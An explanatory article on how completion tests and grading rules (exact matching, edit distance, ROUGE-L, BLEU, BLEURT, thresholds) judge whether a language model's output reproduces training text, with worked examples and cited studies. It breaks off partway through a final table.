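# Grading Model Completions as Exact, Near-Exact or Inexact Matches to Training Data with a Language Model

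## What a completion test measures

A completion test checks whether a language model has memorized a particular text. The tester gives the model the opening of the text, has it write a continuation, and compares that continuation with the original. If the wording matches, the model may have memorized the text during training. It may also have predicted the wording without having memorized it, since much ordinary prose is easy to predict from its opening. Before weighing these explanations, someone has to decide whether a continuation that differs by a few words still counts as a match. Some testers now give that decision to a second language model.

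### From a text to a label

In an invented example, a local history website carries these two sentences: "The lighthouse at Corran Head replaced a wooden tower that burned down in 1871. Its first keeper, a retired schoolteacher, logged every passing ship in green ink." An auditor wants to know whether a chatbot has memorized the page, so she cuts the text after the first sentence. The text before the cut is the prefix, and the text after it is the remainder, which many research papers call the suffix. She gives the chatbot, the audited model, only the prefix and asks it to continue. The text it writes is the completion. She then compares the completion with the remainder and gives the completion a label.

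If the chatbot produces the second sentence word for word, the label is exact match. If it instead writes "Its first keeper, a former schoolteacher, recorded every passing ship in green ink," only two words have changed, so most people would call this a near-exact match. "The new tower stood ninety feet high and guided fishing boats into the harbour" is a sensible continuation, but it shares only its subject with the remainder, so it counts as an inexact match.

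Real tests follow the same order but differ in how much text they give the model and what they include with it. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark that combines text and images, gave three leading models the first 35% of each question along with its picture. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web pages, cut each sampled document in half. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) split mathematics problems at 40, 60 or 80% of their words and gave the model the opening as raw text, with no instruction. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) included an instruction that named the dataset the text came from and told the model to finish the passage as it appears there.

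These choices affect the result. A longer prefix gives the model more context and, when the text has a fixed length, leaves less to reproduce.

Testers can compare a model's completion with the training text by checking whether the two strings are identical, computing a similarity score, or asking a language model, called the grader, to read both and assign a label.

### Tokens and training data

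Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer. The model learns from a very large body of text called the training data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, at each point in that text, the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next.

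To write a completion, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow the prefix, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Under greedy decoding, a common choice in these tests, it always takes the most probable token. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a completion y of ℓ tokens after a prompt p, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, write this in the standard form:

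P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)

To reproduce a long passage reliably, a model must assign a probability close to 100% to almost every correct token. If it assigns 90% to each one, and the tester samples tokens according to those probabilities, the model will reproduce a ten-token remainder exactly about 35% of the time and a fifty-token remainder about 0.5% of the time.

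### Memorization and contamination

Here, memorization means that a model holds information about a specific training text beyond what makes that text predictable to any capable model. Nearly every model can finish "Once upon a", so doing so is little evidence that a model has memorized any particular book of fairy tales.

The most direct way to test for memorization in this sense is to train the same model twice, once with the text and once without it, and compare the two models. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists this as counterfactual memorization, one of several definitions in use. Repeating the training for every text takes far too much computation, so researchers who use this method train a handful of models that each leave out a whole block of data. An auditor outside the company that built the model cannot do even that, but can use the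 completion test as a substitute, because it needs only the text and a way to send the model a prompt.

A completion test is an imperfect measure of memorization. Cooper and colleagues distinguish memorization from extraction, which occurs when a model reproduces memorized text in its output. A model can encode a passage and still not reproduce it reliably under any prompt a tester tries.

Contamination is a narrower idea that applies to testing models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers compare models, and it is contaminated when its material appears in a model's training data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. Contamination is a property of the training data, so it doesn't guarantee that the model has memorized the benchmark. A question can be in the data without leaving a trace in the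 model that anyone can recover. Memorization doesn't imply contamination either, since a model can memorize a song that has nothing to do with any benchmark.

### Who runs the test, and why

Privacy was an early reason to test models for memorization. Training data gathered from the web contains names, addresses and private correspondence, and a model that has memorized them may repeat them to a stranger. Xiong and colleagues recount that in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of memorized examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it with partial strings from its training set.

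A completion test prompts a model with a prefix from the text it is suspected of having memorised, which matters especially for privacy. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, point out that such a prompt measures what a model can be made to reproduce, and that ordinary users rarely type the first fifty tokens of a training document. They compared training prefixes with everyday sentences as prompts for three models with public training data. The longest stretch that an output shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens after a training prefix and 13 to 18 after everyday sentences. With no prompt at all, however, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did after a prefix, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and corpus, though most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates.

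Copyright holders in Germany have already won a case on this kind of evidence. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, asked ChatGPT for the words of nine songs and received lyrics that were sometimes exact and sometimes slightly altered. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court upheld GEMA's claim against OpenAI. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), comparing the original lyrics with the output of a simple prompt was enough to convince the court that the model had memorized them. GEMA's prompts named the song but did not supply its opening lines, so this was not strictly a completion test, but the comparison step was the same. The judgment is not final. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the dispute as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

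Benchmark auditors want to know whether a high score reflects ability or prior exposure to the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of a widely used programming benchmark. One model questioned three others about each task for up to fifteen turns, varying its prompts, and a judge model labelled how much task-specific detail their answers contained. All three could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

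Usually, nobody outside the developer has a model's training data, so an auditor cannot search it. Golchin and Surdeanu designed their test for auditors who have neither the data nor much computing power. Barmina and colleagues did search full training corpora, but this meant they could not study most models, including most of those whose weights anyone can download. Indexing one corpus of about six trillion tokens also took them 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. Even when a search finds a text in the training data, it shows only that the model could have memorized it, so the auditor still has to test whether it did.

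### Matching and memorization are separate questions

A completion test raises two questions: whether the completion matches the remainder, and whether that match shows that the model memorized the text. An answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to both. A person or a grader needs only the two passages and a definition of a match to answer the first, but needs evidence beyond the passages to answer the second.

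An example from Golchin and Surdeanu shows the gap. They gave GPT-4 the first part of an item from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. It describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." They also gave GPT-4 the item's label, which meant that the second part follows from the first. GPT-4 supplied "The cat waited at the top", which matches the dataset exactly.

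It is easy to judge whether the completion matches here, but harder to tell whether the model memorized the item, because anyone who knows how WNLI items work could have written that sentence by replacing "it" with "the cat". Golchin and Surdeanu found that GPT-4 wrote something longer and different when their instruction left out the dataset's name, and they attribute this kind of improvement from naming the dataset to contamination. But the name could also have prompted the model to follow the dataset's usual pattern, which it could know without having memorized the item.

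Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* reports that the court excluded coincidence because the lyrics were too long and too complex. Both sides also agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training, which helped the court in a way that auditors can seldom rely on.

Researchers disagree about how far reproducing a text is evidence that a model was trained on it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) takes the position stated in its title. Cooper and colleagues object that such work treats a text as unseen when near-duplicates of it may remain in the training data. They consider reproduction good evidence once the tester has measured how often the model reproduces comparable texts it cannot have seen (matched controls). Their own figures support some caution about short passages. When the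 model they tested had ten tokens of a Wikipedia passage left to complete, it reproduced 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages written after its training data ended. Memorization could explain the later matches only if some of the supposedly new passages had older copies.

A grading error is a label that differs from the one careful people would give under the same definition. Calling the "former schoolteacher" version of the lighthouse sentence inexact would be a grading error under most definitions of a near-exact match. A false memorization flag is a correctly graded match on a text that the audited model did not memorize. Suppose the lighthouse page ends, "Admission is free, but donations are welcome," and the auditor cuts it just before the last two words. The chatbot will very likely supply them whether or not it has ever processed the page, so the grader can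 correctly report an exact match even if the chatbot did not memorize the page.

### Counting the errors

Four standard terms describe how often a yes-or-no test is right. In another invented example, an auditor collects 200 completions. Careful readers decide that 40 match their remainders, exactly or nearly, and 160 do not. A grader then labels the same 200 completions.

| | Readers: match | Readers: no match |
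|---|---|---|
| Grader: match | 36 | 8 |
| Grader: no match | 4 | 152 |

The 8 completions that the grader wrongly called matches are false positives, and the 4 matches it missed are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of real matches that the grader finds, 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-matches that it correctly rejects, 152 of 160, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-matches that it wrongly calls matches, 8 of 160, or 5%.

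Even with those percentages, 8 of the grader's 44 reported matches (18%) are wrong. That share rises as real matches get rarer. If 10 of the 200 were real matches instead of 40, about half of the reported matches would be wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity.

So far, this concerns only whether completions match the training data. Suppose that 6 of the 36 correctly graded matches are false memorization flags, because the texts are predictable and the model never memorized them. A perfect grader would remove the 8 false positives and recover the 4 missed matches, but these 6 would remain.

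Published error rates should therefore be read carefully, because authors use the same words for both questions. Golchin and Surdeanu report that their best method is 92 to 100% accurate, but this measures agreement with human experts' verdicts, not with a record of the models' training data. Anand's false positives are matches on problems that the models should not have seen. On a set of competition problems from 2026, newer than all seven of his models, exact matching after an 80% prefix flagged 6.2% of model-problem pairs, a specificity of 93.8% on the memorization question. It flagged none after prefixes of 40% and 60%.

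Sensitivity on the memorization question is much harder to measure, since it requires texts that the model is known to have memorized. One workaround is to train the model on chosen texts. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 further on parts of three datasets, and their test then found at least one exact copy from each. This shows that the test can detect memorized text, but not how often it misses it.

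A failure to match is therefore weak evidence that a text was absent from training. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that mark student essays, completion tests flagged none of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection, but the study claims only that there was no "detectable verbatim" memorization. In the tests for *KMMMU*, the models mostly refused to continue the questions or continued them loosely, and a refusal gives the auditor no text to compare.

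## Exact matches and the rules that define them

A program needs explicit rules to identify an exact match, although Golchin and Surdeanu call the term "self-explanatory", and it is for a person comparing two short sentences. For example, the chatbot might reproduce the second lighthouse sentence with a line break where the website has a space, or write the sentence perfectly and then add another. The auditor has to choose rules for whether such completions count as identical to the remainder, and two auditors with different rules can count different numbers of exact matches in the same set of completions.

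### The usual verbatim definition

Most research on verbatim memorization uses a completion test called discoverable extraction, with passages from the training data and greedy decoding. A passage counts as extracted only if the model continues with the true suffix, token for token. If g is the model's continuation and s is a true suffix of ℓ tokens, the score is:

match = 1 if g₁ … g_ℓ = s₁ … s_ℓ, and 0 otherwise

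Cooper and colleagues describe exact matching as the standard metric, in research and in the reports developers publish with new models. The prefix and the suffix are often 50 tokens each. A model that gets 49 of the 50 suffix tokens right scores zero, the same as a model that gets none.

The auditor chooses the length of the suffix, and that choice can greatly change the rate of exact matches. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the suffix from ten tokens to fifty in their Wikipedia test, the share of training passages that the model reproduced fell from 7.54% to 0.74%. A rate of exact matches is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the suffix length. Other researchers use different rules. Huang and colleagues (2024), for example, require at least 32 correct tokens after a prefix of at most 32.

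Two recent studies adapt the usual definition. In one, Barmina and colleagues gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training document and counted a match if the model's next 50 tokens were the same as the document's, after standardizing the spacing. They sampled the outputs, whereas the usual test decodes greedily. Between 1.0% and 2.2% of outputs matched, depending on the model and the corpus.

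Anand cut each problem at a fixed percentage of its words, so the length of the remainder varies. He counts a completion as an exact match if, after normalization, it starts with the whole remainder. His main benchmark was MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With a 60% prefix, the median remainder was 11 words, and with an 80% prefix, 73% of the problems had eight words or fewer left. An exact match in his data can therefore be a short closing phrase, while in Barmina and colleagues' data it is always 50 tokens. Anand suggests requiring a remainder of at least 15 words.

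### Characters, tokens and normalization

Two passages that look identical can have different token sequences, because a tokenizer can split the same word differently depending on what comes before it. When Barmina and colleagues searched training data for particular sentences, they therefore looked up each sentence under two tokenizations of its first word. Cooper and colleagues consider exact token sequences a "brittle" basis for deciding whether a text was in the training data, partly because tokenization can vary in this way.

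Tokenizers also differ between models, so 50 tokens from one may cover more text than 50 from another. Barmina and colleagues therefore measured every length with Llama 2's tokenizer, whichever model they were testing. Auditors can avoid depending on a tokenizer by counting words or characters.

Normalization means rewriting both texts in a standard form before comparing them. The mildest kind turns every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks into a single space. This is usually harmless for prose, since copies of the same web page often differ in their spacing. Some normalization also standardizes characters that computers can store in more than one way, such as é, which can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. The search tool that Barmina and colleagues built separately labels documents that contain an output only after this kind of light normalization, so a reader can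 see how many matches depend on it.

Ignoring case and punctuation is a bigger step. A missing comma rarely matters in a news story, but removing punctuation from a mathematics problem can turn −3 into 3. In some programming languages, even the spaces at the start of a line change what the program does. Anand normalized both texts but does not list the steps, so another auditor cannot tell from his description whether a lost comma or capital letter would have changed a label.

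The table below applies three possible rules to the lighthouse sentence, "Its first keeper, a retired schoolteacher, logged every passing ship in green ink."

| What the chatbot writes | Whole texts identical | Whole texts identical after normalizing spacing | Completion starts with the remainder, ignoring spacing, case and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence with a line break in place of a space | No | Yes | Yes |
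| The sentence without its second comma | No | No | Yes |
| The correct sentence, then another sentence | No | No | Yes |
| "former" in place of "retired" | No | No | No |
| The sentence as far as "ship" | No | No | No |

All three rules are reasonable definitions of an exact match, and they give these five completions zero, one and three exact matches.

### Completions that run on past the remainder

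The third row of the table comes up often, because a model has no information about where the tester's copy of the text ends. Golchin and Surdeanu's grading prompt, the instructions and worked examples they gave to GPT-4, includes an example. The reference is a 23-word passage from a news item about Jupiter's moon Ganymede, which says that some irregular masses may be rock formations held up by the moon's icy shell. The candidate (the completion to be graded) repeats all 23 words unchanged, then adds two sentences, totaling 29 words, about a subsurface ocean and a model of Ganymede's interior that scientists built from spacecraft data.

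This is an exact match under Anand's rule, because the completion starts with the entire remainder. Golchin and Surdeanu present it to GPT-4 as a near-exact match, explaining that the candidate overlaps substantially with the reference "but includes added details". The usual 50-token definition probably can't be applied, because 23 words of English are normally fewer than 50 tokens and the tester would have no reference text to compare the remaining tokens with.

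The label on a single completion can affect whether a whole part of a dataset is called contaminated. Golchin and Surdeanu call a part contaminated if a sample of ten contains at least one exact match or at least two near-exact matches. If the Ganymede completion were the only match in its sample, the result would depend on the run-on rule.

Each rule suits the prompt it was used with. Anand's models had no instruction to stop and wrote 256 tokens every time. The median remainder was only 11 words, so nearly every completion would continue past the end of it. A rule that required the whole texts to be identical would have rejected almost all of them for a reason unrelated to memorization. Golchin and Surdeanu's instruction made stopping in the right place part of the task, so a model that kept writing had not fully completed it.

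Even so, Anand's rule seems better for judging memorization. The 23 words are equally strong evidence whatever follows them. If the dataset's item is an extract from a longer article, the additional sentences may even be the article's next sentences, which would be further evidence of memorization, but the grader cannot check this because it has only the extract. The main danger of ignoring what follows is that very short remainders become easy to match, and a minimum length addresses that more directly than penalizing completions that continue past the end of the item.

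Conversely, a rule can require the whole completion to appear somewhere in the original, which makes shorter completions easier to match. Barmina and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the full match ratio, which is the share of outputs that appear in full, without normalization, in some training document. When they prompted one model with everyday English sentences, 0.57% of its outputs were full matches, but many of these were phrases such as "Thank you!". None of the roughly 10,000 outputs was a full match of at least 50 tokens.

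### A completion that matches a different original

Some datasets contain several items that begin the same way. A completion can then reproduce one of them perfectly and still fail, because the grader compares it with the remainder of another.

Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, encountered this with WNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that includes the dog and the cat. WNLI pairs "Bill passed the gameboy to John because his turn was next" with "John's turn was next", labelled as following from it, and also with "Bill's turn was next", labelled as not following. If the tester picks the item about John as the reference and GPT-4 writes the sentence about Bill, GPT-4 has produced the exact text of a real item, but not of the item under test. The completion isn't a near-exact match either, although only one word differs, because the two sentences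 contradict each other about whose turn it was.

GPT-4 matched the wrong one of an item's two possible sentences often enough to affect the results. The researchers gave it up to 200 completed items as examples and then asked it to complete another. In some runs they included each item's label, which tells the model which of the two sentences to write, and in others they left the labels out. With 200 examples, removing the labels lowered GPT-4's match rate on WNLI by 22.5 percentage points, or 45 of the 200 items tested. Completions that matched the other sentence accounted for the whole drop.

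Golchin and colleagues still counted these completions as failures, in line with earlier work on memorization. They had good reason to, because accepting any item in the dataset that fits makes chance matches more likely. Here, a model that knew only the format of WNLI would match one of the two sentences nearly every time. But an auditor who wants to know whether WNLI was in the training data learns as much from the sentence about Bill as from the sentence about John. A sensible compromise is to list every valid remainder before the test and report two counts, one for matches to the chosen reference and one for matches to any item on the list.

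Putting the label in the prompt avoids much of the problem, and Golchin and Surdeanu had already done this in their earlier study. When they gave GPT-4 the wrong label for the item about the dog and the cat, it wrote "The dog waited at the top", which they classed as inexact. But the label also narrows the choice, which makes the right sentence easier to guess.

Much the same thing happens on a larger scale in ordinary web text. Barmina and colleagues tested Comma, an open model, and found that 2.15% of its outputs began with the correct next 50 tokens of the document it was given. But 13.6% contained a stretch of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in the training data. Part of the gap arises because the second count includes stretches that begin anywhere in an output of up to 256 tokens, while the first count covers only the first 50. Barmina and colleagues conclude that most of the long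 matches came from other documents, so a test with a single reference would have recorded them as failures.

### What exact matching secures, and what it misses

Once an auditor has stated the rules for an exact match, anyone with the two texts can apply them and get the same label, without having to judge whether the passages are similar enough. When Golchin and colleagues had people recheck GPT-4's labels, the reviewers changed only borderline cases between near-exact and inexact matches.

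The completion is less stable than the label. Cooper and colleagues found this when they tested a published method that searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. The method's code feeds the model the correct sentence, without generating any text, and checks that the correct token is the most probable one at every position. In theory, this is equivalent to greedy decoding. Across 16 runs on two versions of Llama 2, 11 prompts passed this check but failed to produce the sentence when the model generated text. Tiny numerical differences between the two ways of running the model were enough to change a token, and under an exact rule one changed token is a failure. These prompts were unusually fragile because the search stops as soon as the correct tokens are barely ahead. An ordinary prefix from a strongly memorized text should leave a wider margin, but an auditor should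 still say which check produced the matches.

The larger problem with exact matching is that it misses obvious copies. Under a strict rule, a completion that reproduces a whole page but changes one comma gets the same label as a completion on an unrelated subject. An auditor who applied such a rule to the song lyrics in the Munich case would have had to exclude every slightly altered verse.

Cooper and colleagues' work on books suggests how much a strict rule can miss. They divided *The Da Vinci Code* into overlapping passages and calculated how much of the book Llama 3.1 70B would very probably reproduce, 50 tokens at a time, if a tester sampled up to 100,000 completions of each passage. The result was 12.3% of the text when every token had to be right, and at least 18.7% when up to five of the 50 tokens could differ. Exact matching here missed at least a third of the text that the looser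 rule found.

A close miss can also become an exact match when the prompt changes. In Golchin and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 completed some items almost correctly after 25 examples and word for word after 50 or 100. They take this as a sign that the earlier completions already came from memory. That is plausible, but a model can also learn from more examples how a dataset's sentences usually run, and so might correct a wrong word without remembering the item. On either explanation, the number of exact matches depends partly on how many examples the prompt includes.

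## Near-exact matches measured by similarity scores

To count slightly altered copies, an auditor needs a rule for how much of the text may change. One way to write such a rule is to choose a distance, which is zero for identical texts and grows as they diverge, and a tolerance, which is the largest distance that still counts as a match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, define the acceptable completions of a remainder s as a set:

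B_ε(s) = { v : dist(v, s) ≤ ε }

Here v is any sequence with as many tokens as s, and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. When ε is 0, the set contains only s, and the rule is exact matching. The set grows quickly as ε rises. For a 50-token remainder and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allowing two substitutions admits more than a trillion sequences, though nearly all of them are nonsense that no model would generate.

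The definition works with any distance, and different distances penalize different changes.

### Counting changed tokens

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length have different tokens. If each word of the lighthouse sentence is one token, the version with "former" in place of "retired" and "recorded" in place of "logged" has a Hamming distance of 2 from the original. The measure works badly when a model adds or drops a word. If the chatbot begins "Its very first keeper" and then copies the rest, every later word shifts one place, and 12 of the first 13 words count as mismatches.

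Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, handles this better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, so adding the word "very" gives a distance of 1. If the test compares a fixed number of tokens, the distance is 2, because the insertion also pushes the last token past the cut-off.

Both distances treat all substitutions alike, so replacing "retired" with "former" increases the distance as much as replacing it with "imaginary". Edit distance also doesn't account for moved text, so moving a clause from the end of a sentence to the beginning can increase it as much as deleting the clause and writing a new one.

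Five edits are few in a 50-token passage and many in an eight-token one, so some researchers divide the edit distance D by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1:

similarity(x, y) = 1 − D(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes this score on characters and requires it to be above 0.9. The printed formula omits the "1 −", so an auditor who copied it would accept only strings that have almost nothing in common. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) has the same omission. The mistake is probably only in the text, since both papers describe the result as a similarity.

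### Measuring shared passages

Another approach is to find the longest unbroken run of words that appears in both texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, divide the length of that run by the length of the remainder. They treat a result of 0.6 or more as a loose match that justifies further testing, but don't claim extraction based on it. Barmina and colleagues report a similar measure, the longest shared stretch, but apply it to all the training data.

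The longest run of matching tokens is easy to explain, but one small change can halve it. If a model reproduces a 50-token passage with one wrong token in the middle, the edit distance is 1 and the longest run is about 25 tokens. The measure also doesn't count anything outside that run, so it can be the same whether the other half of the passage is copied exactly or is unrelated text.

Ahmed and colleagues needed a score for whole books, where small slips break a long copy into many pieces. Their near-verbatim recall works in several steps:

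1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then search the text on either side of it in the same way.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two unmatched words separate them in either text, and discard any run still shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and discard any shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matched words in the runs that are left and divide by the number of words in the book.

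When the method joins two runs, it also checks that the gaps in the two texts are about the same length, to avoid combining unrelated passages. Unmatched words in a gap never count towards the score.

This rule allows for an occasional changed word, but not much more. Suppose a model copies a chapter but rewrites three words after every 15. About 83% of its words match the book in order, yet the score is zero, because the gaps are too wide for the first joining step to bridge and each run is too short to be kept on its own. Passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order can also go uncounted. Ahmed and colleagues accept such misses in exchange for fewer chance matches. Most completion tests involve far fewer than 100 words, so the rule can't apply to them unchanged. Barmina and colleagues use an adaptive version for their shorter outputs.

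### ROUGE-L, BLEU and BLEURT

Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries and translations also have to compare a machine's text with a reference, and auditors have borrowed three of their scores. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for summaries. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with other words allowed in between. If the remainder has m words, the completion has n words and the subsequence has L words, then:

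precision = L / n

recall = L / m

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

Precision is the share of the completion that belongs to the longest common subsequence, and recall is the share of the remainder that belongs to it. The F-score combines the two and is usually what people mean by "the ROUGE-L score". It doesn't depend on where the extra words fall or on what any word means. Common ROUGE software also ignores case and punctuation.

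BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the share of the completion's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the remainder. It averages the four shares and applies a penalty if the completion is too short. A single changed word can stop up to four of the four-word sequences from matching, so BLEU falls faster than ROUGE-L when the changes are scattered. The lighthouse sentence with two changed words has a ROUGE-L of 0.85 and a BLEU of 0.59.

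BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a sentence against a reference. Unlike the other measures, it can give credit for a synonym. This has a drawback in a memorization test, where wording is the main evidence, because a model may be able to infer the meaning of the remainder from the prefix and express it without having memorized any of it.

A BLEURT score is also harder to interpret. Golchin and Surdeanu give the example of a summary in which Harry bought "a new sofa, and he needs grey pillows". GPT-4 wrote that he had bought a new car, followed by two dozen words about how to tell his mother. The ROUGE-L score of 0.12 reflects the mismatch, but the BLEURT score is 0.48. An exact copy of a long film review received a BLEURT score of 0.99. When Golchin and Surdeanu had cut an item in the middle of a sentence, they attached the opening to the completion before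 computing BLEURT, so part of the score came from text they had given the model.

### Near-exact pairs with low scores

Golchin and Surdeanu's grading prompt includes two short pairs that human experts had labelled near-exact. In the first pair, the reference is "Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB" and the completion is "Microsoft has increased the storage capacity of its Hotmail e-mail service to 250MB."

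Common ROUGE software splits "Microsoft's" and "e-mail" into two tokens each, so the reference has 10 tokens and the completion has 14. The longest common subsequence, "microsoft has storage capacity to 250mb", has six tokens. "Hotmail" and "its" appear in both sentences, but in different places, so including either would mean leaving out other words. Precision is 6/14, or 0.43, recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and F is 0.50.

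In the second pair, the reference is "50th Anniversary of Normandy Landings lasts a year", and the completion is "The 50th anniversary celebration of the first Normandy landing will last a year." They are 8 and 13 tokens long, and their common subsequence, "50th anniversary of normandy a year", again has six tokens. Precision is 0.46, recall is 0.75 and F is about 0.57.

Auditors often require a ROUGE-L of 0.75, and both pairs fall well short of it. In a third pair, which passes, the dataset has "Nicolas Cage's son is called Kal-el" and GPT-4 wrote "Nicolas Cage's new son is named Kal-el." Golchin and Surdeanu report a ROUGE-L of 0.82 and a BLEURT of 0.87 for this pair, which both the human experts and GPT-4 labelled near-exact. Splitting "Cage's" and "Kal-el" into two tokens each gives sentences of 8 and 9 tokens with 7 in common, and so the same ROUGE-L of 0.82. Leaving those words whole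 would give 0.77.

ROUGE-L separates these pairs by how many words they share, but the experts gave all three the same label. If their labels are the standard, a threshold of 0.75 misses two of the three. The experts were arguably too generous, since the Hotmail completion reads like a rewrite of the headline, and a model that had memorized only the news could have produced it.

### High scores for changed meanings

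The opposite error, a high score for a completion that changes the meaning, is easy to produce with a one-word edit. Suppose a report says, "The inspectors concluded that the bridge was safe for lorries of up to 40 tonnes and recommended that the council reopen it to traffic before the winter." A completion that changes "was safe" to "was not safe" keeps all 27 original words and adds one, so its ROUGE-L is 0.98. Changing "40 tonnes" to "10 tonnes" gives 0.96.

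Short sentences show the same problem at lower scores. Golchin and Surdeanu classed GPT-4's completion "The dog waited at the top" as inexact, but it shares five of its six words with the dataset's sentence about the cat. Its ROUGE-L is 0.83, slightly higher than the Cage pair's.

The table sets this pair beside the others. The labels are Golchin and Surdeanu's, and the scores follow from the formula for F.

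| Pair | Tokens in reference | Tokens in completion | Shared in order | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | Inexact |
| Nicolas Cage | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0.82 | Near-exact |
| Normandy | 8 | 13 | 6 | 0.57 | Near-exact |
| Hotmail | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.50 | Near-exact |
| Sofa and car | 8 | 25 | 2 | 0.12 | Inexact |

No ROUGE-L threshold can reproduce these five labels, because any threshold high enough to reject the dog sentence also rejects all three near-exact pairs.

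If the auditor wants evidence of memorization, a high score that ignores one reversed meaning may do little harm when the remainder is long. The bridge sentence with an added "not" isn't close in meaning to the original, so it isn't a near-exact match as defined here. It is still good evidence of memorization, because a model is very unlikely to write the other 27 words in order by chance. The dog sentence is weaker evidence, because most of it repeats words from the prefix and GPT-4 missed the only word that distinguishes the two possible answers.

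### Where thresholds come from

The 0.75 threshold for ROUGE-L goes back at least to Xu and colleagues, who used it on much shorter pieces of text. They joined each mathematics problem to its solution, picked five random points in the combined text, and had the model predict the next five tokens at each point. If all five predictions were right, they suspected the model had trained on that item. They also tried looser criteria than exact matching, including a ROUGE-L above 0.75, to allow for items that had been reworded or reformatted before training.

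For two five-word strings, a ROUGE-L above 0.75 means that at least four words match in order. This is approximate because ROUGE software and the model divide text differently. Xu and colleagues do not explain the 0.75 threshold when they introduce it. They use paraphrases to show whether a model predicts the original benchmark better than a reworded copy, although Anand describes the criterion as calibrated against paraphrased references.

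Anand applied the same 0.75 threshold to whole remainders. He first cut each completion to the length of the remainder, so the score is the share of the remainder's words that the model recovers in order. An 11-word remainder then needs nine matching words, so two can be wrong. A 50-word remainder needs 38, so 12 can be wrong. Xu and colleagues require more than 0.75 and Anand at least 0.75, which matters for short texts because a score of exactly 0.75, such as six words out of eight, passes only Anand's rule.

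In Anand's results, match rates depended heavily on how much text was left to complete. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, passed the threshold on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left and on 5.5% of those with at least 25. Across the seven models, between 49% and 73% of all matches came from problems with eight words or fewer left, although these made up only 36% of the problems. Some of this would happen under any matching rule, but it means an average match rate partly reflects how long the benchmark's questions are.

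Ippolito and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.75, but for BLEU, and they chose it by reading examples. One completion that scored 0.76 reproduced most of a copyright licence but left out a parenthesis and ended differently. In their appendix, they report that every example they read above 0.75 was an unambiguous case of memorization, as were some below it. They are more cautious in the main text, where they warn that the threshold may count both too many cases and too few. A threshold of 0.75 is much stricter for BLEU than for ROUGE-L, so the altered lighthouse sentence passes for ROUGE-L but fails for BLEU.

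A better method is to try several thresholds on cases where the right answer is known. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) did this for a leakage test based on short word sequences. In every experiment, a threshold of 0.25 gave the best or nearly the best balance of precision and sensitivity. On one benchmark, two models had perfect results at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These thresholds don't carry over to ROUGE-L or to other kinds of text, but an auditor could use the same procedure with a few hundred completions that people have labelled.

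Cooper and colleagues propose calibration against matched controls in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. This calibration sets a threshold for the probability that a model generates a text, not for how similar two passages must be to count as a match.

### How tolerance changes the extraction rate

The beam-search study by Cooper and colleagues shows how much the tolerance for differences can change a result. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They measured edit distance in tokens and raised the maximum distance that counted as a match from zero to five.

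| Method | Exact matches only | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|
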